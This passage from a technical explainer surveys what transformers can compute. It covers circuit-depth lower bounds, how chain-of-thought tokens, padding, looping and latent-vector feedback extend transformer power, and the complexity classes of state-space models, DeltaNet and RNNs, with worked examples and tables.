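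| Layers | Predicted maximum number of blocks | Accuracy at the maximum | Accuracy with one more block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 22% |
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 51% |
| 3 | 5 | 100% | 37% |
| 4 | 6 | 100% | 49% |
| 5 | 7 | 100% | 75% |
| 6 | 8 | 95% | 66% |
| 7 | 9 | 95% | 77% |
| 8 | 10 | 96% | 31% |
| 9 | 11 | 96% | 27% |
| 10 | 12 | 62% | not tested |

This is an unusually close match between theory and training, though a model that is one layer short still gets many strings right.

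The problem is hard only because these models have no positional encodings. If a head can find the letter immediately before each position, it can mark every change from one letter to the other. Counting the marks gives the number of blocks, so a few layers are enough for any $k$. Yang and colleagues therefore use a different family of strings to prove a similar hierarchy for models with common positional encodings, such as RoPE. They didn't test that version because they expect its limits to appear only on extremely long inputs.

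### Prerequisite trees

For some restricted circuits, theorists can prove that removing one level is enormously expensive. Liu and colleagues applied this to their model of what students have learned. In one version, the levels of the prerequisite tree alternate between concepts that require all of their prerequisites and concepts that require any one of them. Classical theorems by Yao and by Håstad and Goldmann show that for any number of levels $t \ge 2$, there is a tree of this kind that a monotone threshold circuit with $t-1$ levels can compute only with at least

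$$\exp\big(n^{\Omega(1/t)}\big)$$

gates. In a monotone circuit, changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0. If the hidden constant is 1, a three-level tree over a million basic skills would need about $10^{43}$ gates in a two-level circuit.

The result also holds for trees in which a student masters a concept by mastering most of its prerequisites, because a majority rule can reproduce both "all" and "any". If a concept has three prerequisites and the student can never master one of them, the concept requires both of the others. If the student has already mastered one, either of the others is enough.

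Monotonicity is a sensible requirement for a model of learning, since mastering another skill shouldn't make a student less ready for the next course, but transformers don't have to be monotone. Ordinary threshold circuits can compute the hard trees with far fewer levels, and Liu and colleagues state that a comparable limit for these circuits remains open.

They also trained four-layer encoders on majority trees, which did no better than a small network that saw only the total number of mastered skills. With 27 skills, the encoder was right 79.7% of the time and the small network 80.0%. With 729 skills, the encoder was right 68.4% of the time and the small network 68.3%. When training also rewarded correct answers for the intermediate concepts, accuracy was nearly perfect on trees with three or four levels. The failures on small trees therefore came from training, not from a limit on what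 the architecture can compute.

### How easily a larger model escapes

| Problem | Models that provably fail | What is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Hard attention with any fixed number of layers | Two layers of soft attention |
| The birthday of someone's father, with $n$ people | One layer with $H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n$ | Two layers |
| Matching triples | One layer with $mpH$ below about $N/\log\log N$ | A wide enough layer, or attention that scores triples |
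| $L$ lookups with the codes at the end | Masked models with $L$ layers and $Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$ | $L+1$ layers |
| $k+1$ alternating blocks | $k$ layers with fixed precision and no positional encodings | $k+1$ layers |

Threshold circuits of constant depth can solve every problem in this table for any fixed $L$ and $k$. The theorems therefore show that one transformer cannot do what a slightly larger or differently built one can, and a developer could usually get past such a limit by adding a layer. The conditional limits apply to every fixed number of layers and every polynomial width, but only if the conjectures behind them are true.

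## How generated tokens extend what a transformer can compute

A language model generates text one token at a time, adding each new token to its input and then running all its layers again. Within a single pass, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so in an 80-layer model, what layer 80 computes can't return to layer 1. Once the model turns that result into a token, however, the next pass reads it in at layer 1, and all 80 layers can build on it. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens gives this model up to 80,000 layers of computation in sequence. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero.

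Let $f$ be the function that one pass computes, from a text to its next token. Then $k$ passes compute $f^k$, where

$$f^0(x) = x,\qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^k(x)\cdot f\big(f^k(x)\big)$$

and the dot means that the new token goes at the end of the text. The proof that transformers stay inside TC0 covers $f$ but not $f^k$ with a growing $k$, because the circuit for $k$ passes is $k$ times as deep.

Each generated token can carry only a little information from the upper layers back to layer 1. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the limit is 17 bits per token. Later positions can also attend to the vectors at earlier positions, but a vector from one layer feeds only into the layers above it.

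### Following the cups one swap at a time

Suppose cups A to E stand in places 1 to 5 and the prompt lists five swaps. For each swap, the model can write one token for the resulting arrangement, using a vocabulary with a token for each of the 120 possible arrangements.

| Pass | Last arrangement | Next swap | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCDE | 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 2 | BACDE | 2 and 3 | BCADE |
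| 3 | BCADE | 4 and 5 | BCAED |
| 4 | BCAED | 3 and 5 | BCDEA |
| 5 | BCDEA | 1 and 5 | ACDEB |

If the ball is under cup A, it ends at place 1. Each pass has to fetch the next swap and look up the result in a table with 1,200 rows, one for each pairing of arrangement and swap. The table stays the same size however long the list of swaps is.

Fetching the right swap is the harder part, because the $k$-th token of the chain has to find the $k$-th swap in the prompt. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, do this with an attention head that spreads its weight evenly over the chain so far, which gives the fraction $1/k$. Layer normalization then turns this fraction into the vector

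$$\phi_k = \frac{(1,\ k,\ -1,\ -k)}{\sqrt{2(1+k^2)}}.$$

The transformer computes $\phi_k$ the same way from the position of the $k$-th swap in the prompt. The dot product of $\phi_j$ and $\phi_k$ is 1 if $j = k$ and smaller otherwise, so a hard attention head selects the $j$-th swap.

The same construction works for every machine with a fixed number of states and uses $n+1$ generated tokens for an input of length $n$. Fixed-depth transformers can therefore follow the cups through a list of any length if they generate these intermediate tokens, but they can't do so without them unless TC0 = NC1.

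### What a given number of tokens allows

| Tokens before the answer | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $n$ | Every finite-state problem, including the cups, but nothing that takes much more than $n^2$ steps |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

Most of this table follows from two inclusions that Merrill and Sabharwal proved. If $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ contains the problems that transformers can solve with $t$ tokens, then

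$$\mathsf{TIME}(t)\ \subseteq\ \mathsf{CoT}(t)\ \subseteq\ \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t^2+n^2).$$

A fixed-depth transformer that generates $t$ tokens can carry out $t$ steps of a simple computer. Such a computer can imitate the transformer in about $t^2+n^2$ steps, where $n$ is the input length, ignoring logarithmic factors. The squares appear because every new token attends to all the earlier ones. If $t$ can be any power of $n$, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, those a computer can solve in polynomial time. These include finding a path through a directed graph and computing the output of a circuit.

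The proof of the first inclusion assumes averaging hard attention, log precision and a form of layer normalization that can act on selected parts of a vector. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal caution that training may not find them.

A transformer that generates logarithmically many tokens stays inside L, because a program with logarithmic memory can store the whole chain and recompute each pass. Li and colleagues lower this limit to TC0 by having a circuit test every possible chain in parallel. With a vocabulary of two symbols, for example, there are 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens. For each chain, the circuit runs a copy of the one-pass circuit at every position to check that the model would have generated the token there. Only one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. With $c\log n$ tokens, the number of possible chains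 is a fixed power of $n$, so the circuit remains polynomial in size and constant in depth.

When the model has log precision, the gain from longer chains depends on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ P. At constant precision it doesn't depend on any conjecture, because a single pass stays inside AC0 and so can't compute parity, while a chain can compute it by writing down whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

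Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove without relying on any conjecture that transformers can solve strictly more problems with $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ tokens than with $r(n)$, for any reasonable length $r(n)\ge n$ and any $\varepsilon>0$. To see why, suppose that $n^{1.1}$ tokens were no better than $n$. Take a problem that can be solved with $n^{1.2}$ tokens and pad its input with blanks to length $N=n^{1.2/1.1}$. The same chain then has $N^{1.1}$ tokens, so by assumption $N$ tokens would be enough. Since $N$ is less than $n^{1.1}$, the assumption also implies that $n$ tokens would be enough. Repeating the argument would show that $n$ tokens are as good as $n^{1.3}$, then $n^{1.4}$, and eventually $n^9$. But the two inclusions above, together with the theorem that computers can solve more problems in more time, imply that $n^9$ tokens are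 better than $n$. Therefore, no fixed power of $n$ is enough for every problem in P.

### Simulating circuits and Turing machines

Li and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates by generating $T$ tokens. The model computes one gate per token, in an order that puts every gate after its inputs. For example, take a circuit with inputs $a$ and $b$, where gate $c$ is NOT $a$ and gate $d$ is $c$ AND $b$. If $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, the model writes "1" for $c$, reads it back, and writes "1" for $d$. The circuit's depth doesn't matter, because a gate at level 1,000 takes one token like any other.

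The positional encodings specify the circuit the model computes. At each position, they give the type of the next gate and the locations of its two inputs. The construction needs only constant precision and vectors whose length grows with $\log n$, but each circuit requires its own positional encodings, with one entry for every gate. A deployed model uses the same positional encodings for every task.

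The simulation of a Turing machine needs only one set of weights for inputs of every length, though the precision has to grow slowly. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. Given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, the rules determine what the machine writes, which way the head moves and what state comes next. Some Turing machines can run any program written on their tape, so a single transformer could run whatever program its prompt contains.

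The transformer has nowhere to store the tape, so Merrill and Sabharwal have it write one token per step that records only the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. Kolaitis and Sengupta break the next step into three parts. The model adds up the earlier moves to find where the head is now, finds the last time the head was in that cell, and reads the symbol it wrote there.

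| Step | Cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a | right |
| 2 | 2 | b | right |
| 3 | 3 | c | left |
| 4 | 2 | ? | ? |

At step 4, the head's moves add up to one place to the right, so it is at cell 2. It last visited that cell at step 2 and wrote b, so it now reads b. A feed-forward block then applies the rule for b and the current state. If the head had never visited cell 2, the model would look up the cell's original symbol in the prompt.

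### Realistic numbers and limited context

These constructions need very precise attention. The swap at position 1,000 scores 1 with its own query, and its neighbor scores about $5\times10^{-13}$ less. Ordinary 32-bit floats round both scores to 1. Softmax would also spread its weight over many neighbors unless the model multiplied the scores by an enormous factor.

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, avoid this by writing positions in binary, in vectors that contain only −1, 0 and 1. Any two positions then differ in at least one whole digit, a difference large enough that softmax and rounding can't erase it. The model needs more layers, however, because it finds the head's last visit to a cell by binary search, with one digit per layer. This takes about 20 layers for a chain of a million tokens.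 They calculate that the common bfloat16 format is precise enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens.

Their paper compares the known constructions. The table shows how each one scales when the machine runs for $t$ steps and uses $s$ cells of tape.

| Construction | Layers | Bits per number | Parameters | Tokens | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal, hard attention | constant | $\log t$ | constant | $t$ | $t$ |
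| Li and colleagues, softmax | constant | constant | $t(\log t)^2$ | $t\log t$ | $t\log t$ |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, softmax | $\log t$ | $\log\log t$ | $(\log t)^3$ | $t$ | $t$ |
| The same with summaries | $\log s$ | $\log\log s$ | $(\log s)^3$ | $t$ | $s$ |

The last row concerns the size of the context window. An ordinary chain keeps every step in the context, even after later steps have overwritten its result. In a summarized chain, the model regularly writes down the current tape, state and head position, then continues from this summary alone. Suppose a computation takes a million steps but uses only 1,000 cells. Ignoring constant factors, the model can start from a 1,000-token summary, simulate 1,000 steps and write a new summary. It needs at most about 3,000 tokens of context at a time, and it generates about two million tokens in total instead of one million. If it summarized more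 often, most of the tokens would go to summaries, and if it summarized less often, it would need a larger window.

Brösamle and Eckstein also trained a 12-layer model to solve Sudokus this way, with 512 tokens between summaries. It solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles in the test set, each of which took between one and nine million tokens.

A transformer's context window limits its memory, and the total number of tokens limits its computing time. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a proof by Li and Wang that a transformer with a window of size $s(n)$ can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to $s(n)$.

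### How short a chain can be

A chain of thought gives up the parallelism that makes transformers fast. Combining 1,024 swaps in pairs takes ten rounds, but following them one at a time in a chain of thought takes 1,024 passes, and each pass can't start until the previous one finishes. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical, even though it is enough for every problem in P.

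Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, studied how far a chain of thought can be shortened in models where each attention head copies from a single position. Their bounds don't depend on any conjecture. The lengths in the table leave out constant factors.

| Problem | A chain needs at least | This length is enough |
|---|---|---|
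| Parity of $N$ bits | $N$ | $N$ |
| Multiplying two $N$-digit binary numbers | $N$ | $N\log N$ |
| Median of $N$ numbers | $N$ | $N$ |
| Finding a route with $E$ one-way streets and $V$ towns | $E\log V$ | $E\log V$ |

For multiplication, the minimum chain length applies even to computing only the middle digit. The school method would take about $N^2$ tokens; the shorter chain uses the Fourier transform instead. The chain for finding routes is about as long as the map, much shorter than the quadratic chain that Merrill and Sabharwal described.

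The proof extends Hahn's method of fixing some of the input bits so that each vector depends on only a few of the rest. Suppose the input has a million bits, Hahn's method fixes 100,000 of them, and each token of the chain then depends on at most 1,000 of the others. Fixing those 1,000 bits determines the token, so for a chain of 100 tokens, fixing another 100,000 bits determines the whole chain and the answer. Flipping any one of the 800,000 bits still free changes the parity but not the answer, so the model must be wrong on some input.

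Amiri and colleagues find that a finite-state problem either lies in AC0, in which case these models need no chain, or requires a chain that grows in proportion to the input. Following the cups requires the long chain because a list of steps that each either swap cups 1 and 2 or do nothing encodes parity, which is not in AC0.

The bounds don't apply to ordinary attention. Two layers of soft attention can compute parity without a chain of thought, and TC0 contains multiplication and the median. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic type of transformer could solve these problems with a much shorter chain that training could find.

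### Blank tokens add room but not depth

Suppose a model writes 1,000 dots before its answer instead of 1,000 intermediate results. The dots are the same for every question, so the model could receive them with the prompt and process everything in one pass. No intermediate result is fed back into layer 1, and the model can still solve only problems in TC0.

With polynomially many blank tokens, a fixed-depth transformer can solve every problem in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove this in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, using the logical sentences that describe TC0. For example, to check that no b comes before an a in a text of 100 letters, the model gets 10,000 blanks, one for each pair of positions. The blank for positions 3 and 7 tests whether position 3 has a b and position 7 has an a. All the blanks do this at once, and an attention head then checks whether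 any found such a pair. For a text of $n$ letters, a logical sentence with $k$ variables takes $n^k$ blanks and one layer for each level of nesting. Padded models get beyond TC0 only if they also repeat some of their layers.

London and Kanade reach the same limit by giving each gate and wire of a circuit its own blank, or pause token. As with circuits described in the prompt, each level of gates takes two transformer layers, so a transformer with a million blanks can evaluate a circuit with about a million gates and wires only if the circuit has at most half as many levels as the transformer has layers. The circuit simulation by Li and colleagues shows why the content of the tokens matters, because a transformer that generates a million tokens can evaluate a circuit with a million gates and any number of levels.

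Amiri and colleagues prove that, in models whose attention heads each copy from one position, computing parity with a chain of running parities takes about $N$ tokens. If the model writes dots instead, the number of dots has to grow faster than any fixed power of $N$.

Experiments with language models are consistent with this account. London and Kanade report that Goyal and colleagues improved a model's results on mathematical and common-sense questions by pretraining it with up to 50 pause tokens. Li and colleagues cite a test in which researchers prompted a model to write one dot for each token a solution would need. The model did no better than when it answered directly.

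The tokens have to carry intermediate results, but the theorems don't require them to be readable by people. Any code works if the model's later passes can decode it.

### A claimed limit on language-model agents

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that complexity theory limits what language models and agents built from them can do. According to their theorem, a model or agent will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt of $N$ tokens contains a task that takes $n^3$ steps or more, with $n<N$. They reason that a model with vectors of $d$ numbers performs about $N^2 d$ operations, so it can't correctly carry out a task that needs more.

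Sikka and Sikka explain that the model does a calculation of this size for every token it generates, but their proof mistakenly counts a whole response as a single pass. They measured 109 billion operations when a Llama model with three billion parameters reads a 17-token prompt. That is about 6.4 billion per token, so a response of 10,000 tokens takes at least 64 trillion, nearly 600 times as many. With $T$ generated tokens, the total is closer to $(N+T)^2d$. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can simulate $T$ steps of any Turing machine by generating $T$ tokens.

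Some of the examples fail even for a single pass. Multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices takes $n^3$ multiplications by the usual method, but the prompt has to contain $2n^2$ numbers. For $n=100$, there are a million multiplications and at least 20,000 tokens, and attention alone compares up to 400 million pairs of positions. Matrix multiplication is also in TC0, because each entry of the result is a sum of products.

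Another example is counting the strings of length $k$ that can be formed from $n$ tokens. The answer is $n^k$, which doesn't require listing the strings, but Sikka and Sikka consider the task impossible for large values because the list is exponentially long. If the task is to write out the list, the model runs a new pass for every token, so the amount of computation grows with the output.

They also argue that one agent generally can't verify another's work, because checking a solution takes at least as long as finding it. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample. To check whether $AB=C$, an agent can choose a random vector $r$ of 0s and 1s and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. For $n=1{,}000$, this takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion. Each check misses an error at most half the time, so 20 checks with new random vectors reduce the chance of missing it to at most one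 in a million.

The paper's main example of verification is a claim that a certain tour of 20 cities is the shortest. Comparing it with every other tour would mean checking about $10^{17}$ routes. A standard method from 1962, which stores the best partial tours, needs only about 400 million steps. An agent that can run code only has to write a short program for this method and run it on an ordinary computer.

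Sikka and Sikka give two reasons to doubt that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, escape the limit. The first is that each step still has the same complexity. But each instruction in a computer processor also has fixed complexity, and the processor can do complex computations by running many of them. The second reason, that the token budget is far too small for many tasks, is sound. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. The Alignment Forum post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* points out that a model that has to write out the solution for $n$ disks must list $2^n-1$ moves. That is over a million moves for 20 disks and over a billion for 30. A model with a code tool could instead write a program of a few lines to print them.

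A corrected version of the limit would count both tokens and tools. A model that may write $T$ tokens and has no tools can't solve problems that take much more than $(n+T)^2$ steps. The hierarchy theorem by Le and colleagues shows that for any budget that is a fixed power of $n$, some problem in P can't be solved within it. Tools raise the limit to whatever the attached computers can do. Finding a provably shortest tour of many cities can still be infeasible, but then it is infeasible for every known method, not just for language models. Sikka and Sikka concede that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities" and mention composite systems as a remedy. Many agents are already composite systems, because they run a model in a loop with other software.

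A limit on computation doesn't force a model to give false answers. When a model can't solve a problem within that limit, it can output "I don't know", and a single pass is enough to produce the first token of that answer.

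## How recurrence extends what a transformer can compute

A chain of thought adds sequential steps because each new pass reads the written tokens back in at layer 1. Models can also add steps without writing anything, by running the same layers several times before choosing a token, feeding their last vector back in as input, or carrying a state from each position to the next. If the number of steps grows with the input, any of these forms of recurrence can take a model beyond TC0.

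### Looping a block of layers

A looped transformer runs one block of layers several times in a single forward pass, with the same weights each time. The number of loops can depend on the input length, $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that about $\log_2 n$ loops are enough for every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including tracking cups as they are shuffled.

The construction combines neighboring groups of swaps in pairs. Suppose cups A to E stand in places 1 to 5 and the list has eight swaps: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 3 and 5, 1 and 5, 2 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 5. The table shows what each group of swaps would do to a row that starts as ABCDE.

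| Round | Swaps in each group | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | BCADE, ABDEC, EDCBA, CEADB |
| 2 | 4 | BCDEA, CAEBD |
| 3 | 8 | DBACE |

In round 2, for example, the result ABDEC means that the cups in places 4, 5 and 3 move to places 3, 4 and 5. Rearranging BCADE this way gives BCDEA. After three rounds, the ball under cup A is at place 3. Following the swaps one at a time would take eight steps.

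In the transformer, every position starts out active and stores its own swap. In each round, every second active position finds the nearest active position before it, looks up their combined rearrangement in a table and stores it. The other active positions become inactive. If the length isn't a power of two, an extra token at the end of the text collects the leftover groups.

The loop has eight layers, most of which find which positions are still active by counting them and checking whether the count is even. Nine more layers follow the last pass through the loop. A list of a million swaps takes 20 passes, or 169 layers in all, but these use only 17 layers' worth of weights, which work for lists of any length. A transformer without a loop needs only 85 layers for this list because each layer can have the number of its round built into its weights, but it works only up to the length its designers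 chose.

For one-way streets, the loop has two layers, which together carry out one round of the route-doubling method. The first layer uses a blank token for each combination of start, midpoint and end to test whether there are known routes from the start to the midpoint and from the midpoint to the end. The second checks, for each start and end, whether any midpoint worked.

A transformer that loops a fixed number of times still has a fixed depth. An eight-layer block that always runs ten times is an 80-layer transformer with repeated weights, so it stays in TC0 like any other fixed-depth transformer. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) lists recurrent depth among the rumors about the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the rumor is true and the number of loops has a maximum, a single pass of Astra would also be in TC0. In practice, a maximum may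 matter little for problems like the cups, since 20 loops are already enough for a million tokens.

### More loops and larger classes

Padding tokens let us state exactly what loops add. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with polynomially many padding tokens and about $(\log n)^d$ loops solve exactly the problems in TC$^d$, the class of polynomial-size threshold circuits with depth proportional to $(\log n)^d$. For an input of $n$ = 1,000,000 tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, so ignoring constants, TC$^1$ corresponds to 20 loops, TC$^2$ to 400 and TC$^3$ to 8,000. Together, the TC$^d$ classes for all $d$ make up NC, the class of problems with fast parallel algorithms.

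To solve a problem in TC$^d$, a looped transformer first constructs the circuit for the given input length. A program with logarithmic memory can write out this circuit, so constructing it reduces to finding paths in a directed graph, which a looped transformer can do. The transformer stores the circuit's description in the blank padding tokens, then uses further loops to evaluate the gates level by level.

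TC1 contains all of NL, so it includes the one-way-street problem. It also includes checking whether a sentence follows the rules of a fixed context-free grammar, the type of grammar that defines most programming languages. If the prompt also supplies the grammar, the problem is P-complete, so a transformer that loops $(\log n)^k$ times cannot solve it for any constant $k$ unless NC = P.

Precision matters here as it does without loops. Svete and colleagues showed that with a constant number of bits per number, $(\log n)^d$ loops give AC$^d$, which has the same depth as TC$^d$ but no threshold gates. The union of the AC$^d$ classes over all $d$ is also NC, so a model can make up for low precision with more loops.

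### Feeding vectors back in

Choosing a token discards most of what the last layer computed. A token holds only about 17 bits, while a vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers holds 131,072. Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), a 2024 method, skips the token and uses the last layer's vector directly as the next input. The vector doesn't have to correspond to any word, and *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) notes that people can no longer read the intermediate steps.

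A run of $T$ steps through $L$ layers has a depth of about $TL$ whether each step passes on a token or a vector, but a vector can carry many results at once. After reading the eight swaps, the first vector could hold the four results of round 1, the next vector the two results of round 2, and the third the final arrangement. More generally, Xu and Sato (2025) proved in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that Coconut can compute a whole level of a circuit at each step if its vectors grow with the size of the circuit.

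That condition matters for long inputs. An arrangement of five cups takes seven bits, so 131,072 bits can hold at most 18,724 arrangements, enough for the first round on a list of about 37,000 swaps. A looped transformer avoids this limit by storing the results across many positions.

A vector could also hold several possible next steps in a search, whereas a written chain of thought has to commit to one. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes this possibility but argues that, in a model trained on chess, the weights matter more than the latent scratchpad.

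Feeding back vectors makes training harder than feeding back tokens. If a solution is already written down, all its tokens are known, so the model can train on every position in parallel. A fed-back vector isn't known until the model has processed the previous position, so exact training would have to go through the text one position at a time, as with the recurrent networks that preceded transformers.

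Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, found a way around this for a model that feeds back both the token and the vector. If $e_t$ is the new token's embedding and $h_{t-1}$ the last layer's previous vector, the next input is

$$W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t).$$

Here $W^H$ and $W^G$ are trained matrices, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The token therefore controls how much of each entry of the vector is kept.

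In training, the model first reads the whole text in parallel without feedback. In a second pass over the text, each position receives the vector its left neighbor produced in the first pass. A third pass uses the vectors from the second. In one schedule, 75% of training batches had one pass, 22% had two and 3% had three, for an average of 1.28. The loss stayed flat through 30 passes with this schedule, but when the three-pass batches were left out, the feedback became unstable if it ran for longer than in training.

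Wang and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on up to 400 billion tokens. The models matched or came close to ordinary transformers trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and often wrote shorter solutions. Feedback adds less than 1% overhead to generating a token. As Wang and colleagues note, it doesn't increase the depth of generation beyond $TL$.

The vectors almost stopped changing after three passes, though the researchers don't fully understand why. This suggests that a fixed-depth computation about three times as deep as a single pass gives nearly the same vectors as running the feedback through the whole text in order. On the text they tested, the model apparently used the feedback to pass on richer information but not to carry out long sequences of dependent steps.

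The prompt also gets only a fixed number of passes, usually one or two, so the model remains in TC0 if it has to answer with its first token.

Two papers from November 2026 vary the design. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* adds a transformed copy of the previous vector to the token's embedding. During generation, the model stores only one more vector than an ordinary transformer. *Attention Latent Feedback* also feeds back the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward steps, so that lower layers can use the results of higher ones directly.

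### Carrying a state along the text

Recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which transformers largely replaced, read a text one token at a time and update a state vector with a rule such as

$$h_t = \max(0,\ A h_{t-1} + B x_t).$$

To follow the cups, the state only has to record which of the 120 arrangements is current, and a single layer can do this for a list of any length. But the maximum makes each update nonlinear. There is no general shortcut for combining many nonlinear updates in parallel, so the hardware has to perform them in order.

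State-space models such as S4 and Mamba leave out the nonlinearity, so that

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t.$$

Starting from an empty state, the third state is then

$$h_3 = A_3A_2B_1x_1 + A_3B_2x_2 + B_3x_3.$$

State-space models update their state with matrix products, which can be combined in pairs, just like swaps, so the hardware can process a long text in parallel. The update looks sequential, and the models' designers hoped they would track a changing situation better than transformers. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that two of these models, S4 and Mamba, stay in TC0 with any fixed number of layers.

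The reason is that the matrices $A_t$ are too simple. In S4 they are the same at every step, so the model needs only powers of one matrix, which threshold circuits can compute in constant depth. In Mamba they depend on the input but are diagonal, so each entry of the state is multiplied by its own number and doesn't affect the others. The product of these matrices is a list of ordinary products, which is also in TC0. It doesn't depend on the order of the factors, whereas following the cups does depend on order.

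If $A_t$ can be any matrix that depends on the input, one linear layer can track the ball under the cups. The state has a 1 at the ball's place and 0s elsewhere, and each swap multiplies it by a matrix that exchanges two entries. Merrill and colleagues trained a model of this kind on sequences of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. One layer worked at every length they tested, as did one layer of an RNN. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences.

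The last three also needed more layers on a solvable group of 60 elements, whose word problem is in TC0 because the group is solvable. The TC0 limit may therefore not be the only cause of their failures on the cups.

Arbitrary matrices are expensive, so newer designs use restricted ones. DeltaNet uses

$$A_t = I - \beta_t\, k_t k_t^{\top},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the input determines the vector $k_t$ and the number $\beta_t$. Take $k_t = (1,-1,0,0,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and a ball at place 1, so that the state is $(1,0,0,0,0)$. With $\beta_t = 2$ the new state is $(0,1,0,0,0)$, which is exactly a swap of places 1 and 2. With $\beta_t = 1$ it is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0,0,0)$, and the model no longer knows where the ball is.

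The permitted range of $\beta_t$ therefore affects what a DeltaNet can compute. Grazzi and colleagues showed that, at fixed precision, a DeltaNet with $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 can't compute parity, but one that allows values up to 2 can. According to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), they also showed that products of such matrices are enough for every finite-state problem. *DeltaProduct* (2025) applies several of these matrices per token, which increases computation in proportion to their number. Four matrices are enough for any rearrangement of five cups.

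*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) arranges these designs by computational power. The last column gives the depth of an equivalent circuit built from two-input gates, which are closer to real hardware than gates with unlimited inputs.

| Type of layer | What it can compute | Depth with two-input gates |
|---|---|---|
| S4, Mamba | Only problems in TC0 | $\log n$ |
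| Linear, with matrices that rearrange and rescale entries | NC1-complete problems | $\log n$ |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | PNC1-complete problems | Slightly more than $\log n$ |
| Nonlinear RNN, log precision | L-complete problems | Probably $(\log n)^2$ |
| Nonlinear RNN, polynomial precision | P-complete problems | More than any power of $\log n$ if NC ≠ P |

PNC1 lies between NC1 and L. Its circuits have logarithmic depth but add, subtract and multiply numbers, and the answer is yes if the result is positive.

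In a circuit whose gates each have only two inputs, adding up $n$ numbers takes about $\log n$ levels, so transformers also need logarithmic depth. A linear layer that can follow the cups is therefore about as parallel as attention. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, Merrill and colleagues put the extra factor in depth at about 3 for DeltaNet and RWKV-7. For a nonlinear RNN with log precision, it would be 16 to 20 at the same lengths.

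Developers have trained both DeltaNet and RWKV-7 at large scale. The proof that transformers are limited to TC0 doesn't apply to a language model containing such layers, even for a single pass.

These layers have a state with a fixed number of entries, so they need little memory for a long text but, unlike attention, can't look up an arbitrary earlier token. A log-precision RNN takes $n$ sequential steps but can solve only problems in L, because its state never holds more than about $\log n$ bits. A transformer with $\log n$ loops takes far fewer sequential steps, but it keeps a vector for every position, so it can solve every problem in NL if it has enough blanks.

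### What loops and chains each compute more cheaply

The number of loops a problem needs depends on the depth of the computation, while the length of a chain of thought depends on the computation's size. A looped transformer following the cups can do each round of pairing in one loop, but a chain of thought that writes one result per token needs about as many tokens as there are swaps.

Xu and Sato proved that this difference holds even for the best possible chains if standard conjectures are true. A transformer can solve every problem in TC$^k$ with $(\log n)^k$ loops, but only problems in TC$^{k-1}$ with the same number of generated tokens.

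For an input of a million tokens, $k=2$ corresponds to a chain of 400 tokens, which you can divide into 20 blocks of 20. A constant-depth circuit can compute each block, since logarithmically long chains stay in TC0. The whole chain therefore needs only about 20 such circuits in a row, which puts it in TC1.

They compared trained models on four tasks. The table gives accuracy for the smallest numbers of steps that worked reasonably well.

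| Task | Looped transformer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 elements of a non-solvable group | 100% with 6 loops | 100% with 32 tokens |
| Finding a route, 32 towns | 99.0% with 6 loops | 100% with 64 tokens |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% with 4 loops | 82.5% with 64 tokens |
| Counting the edits between two strings | 90.7% with 8 loops | 94.8% with 64 tokens |

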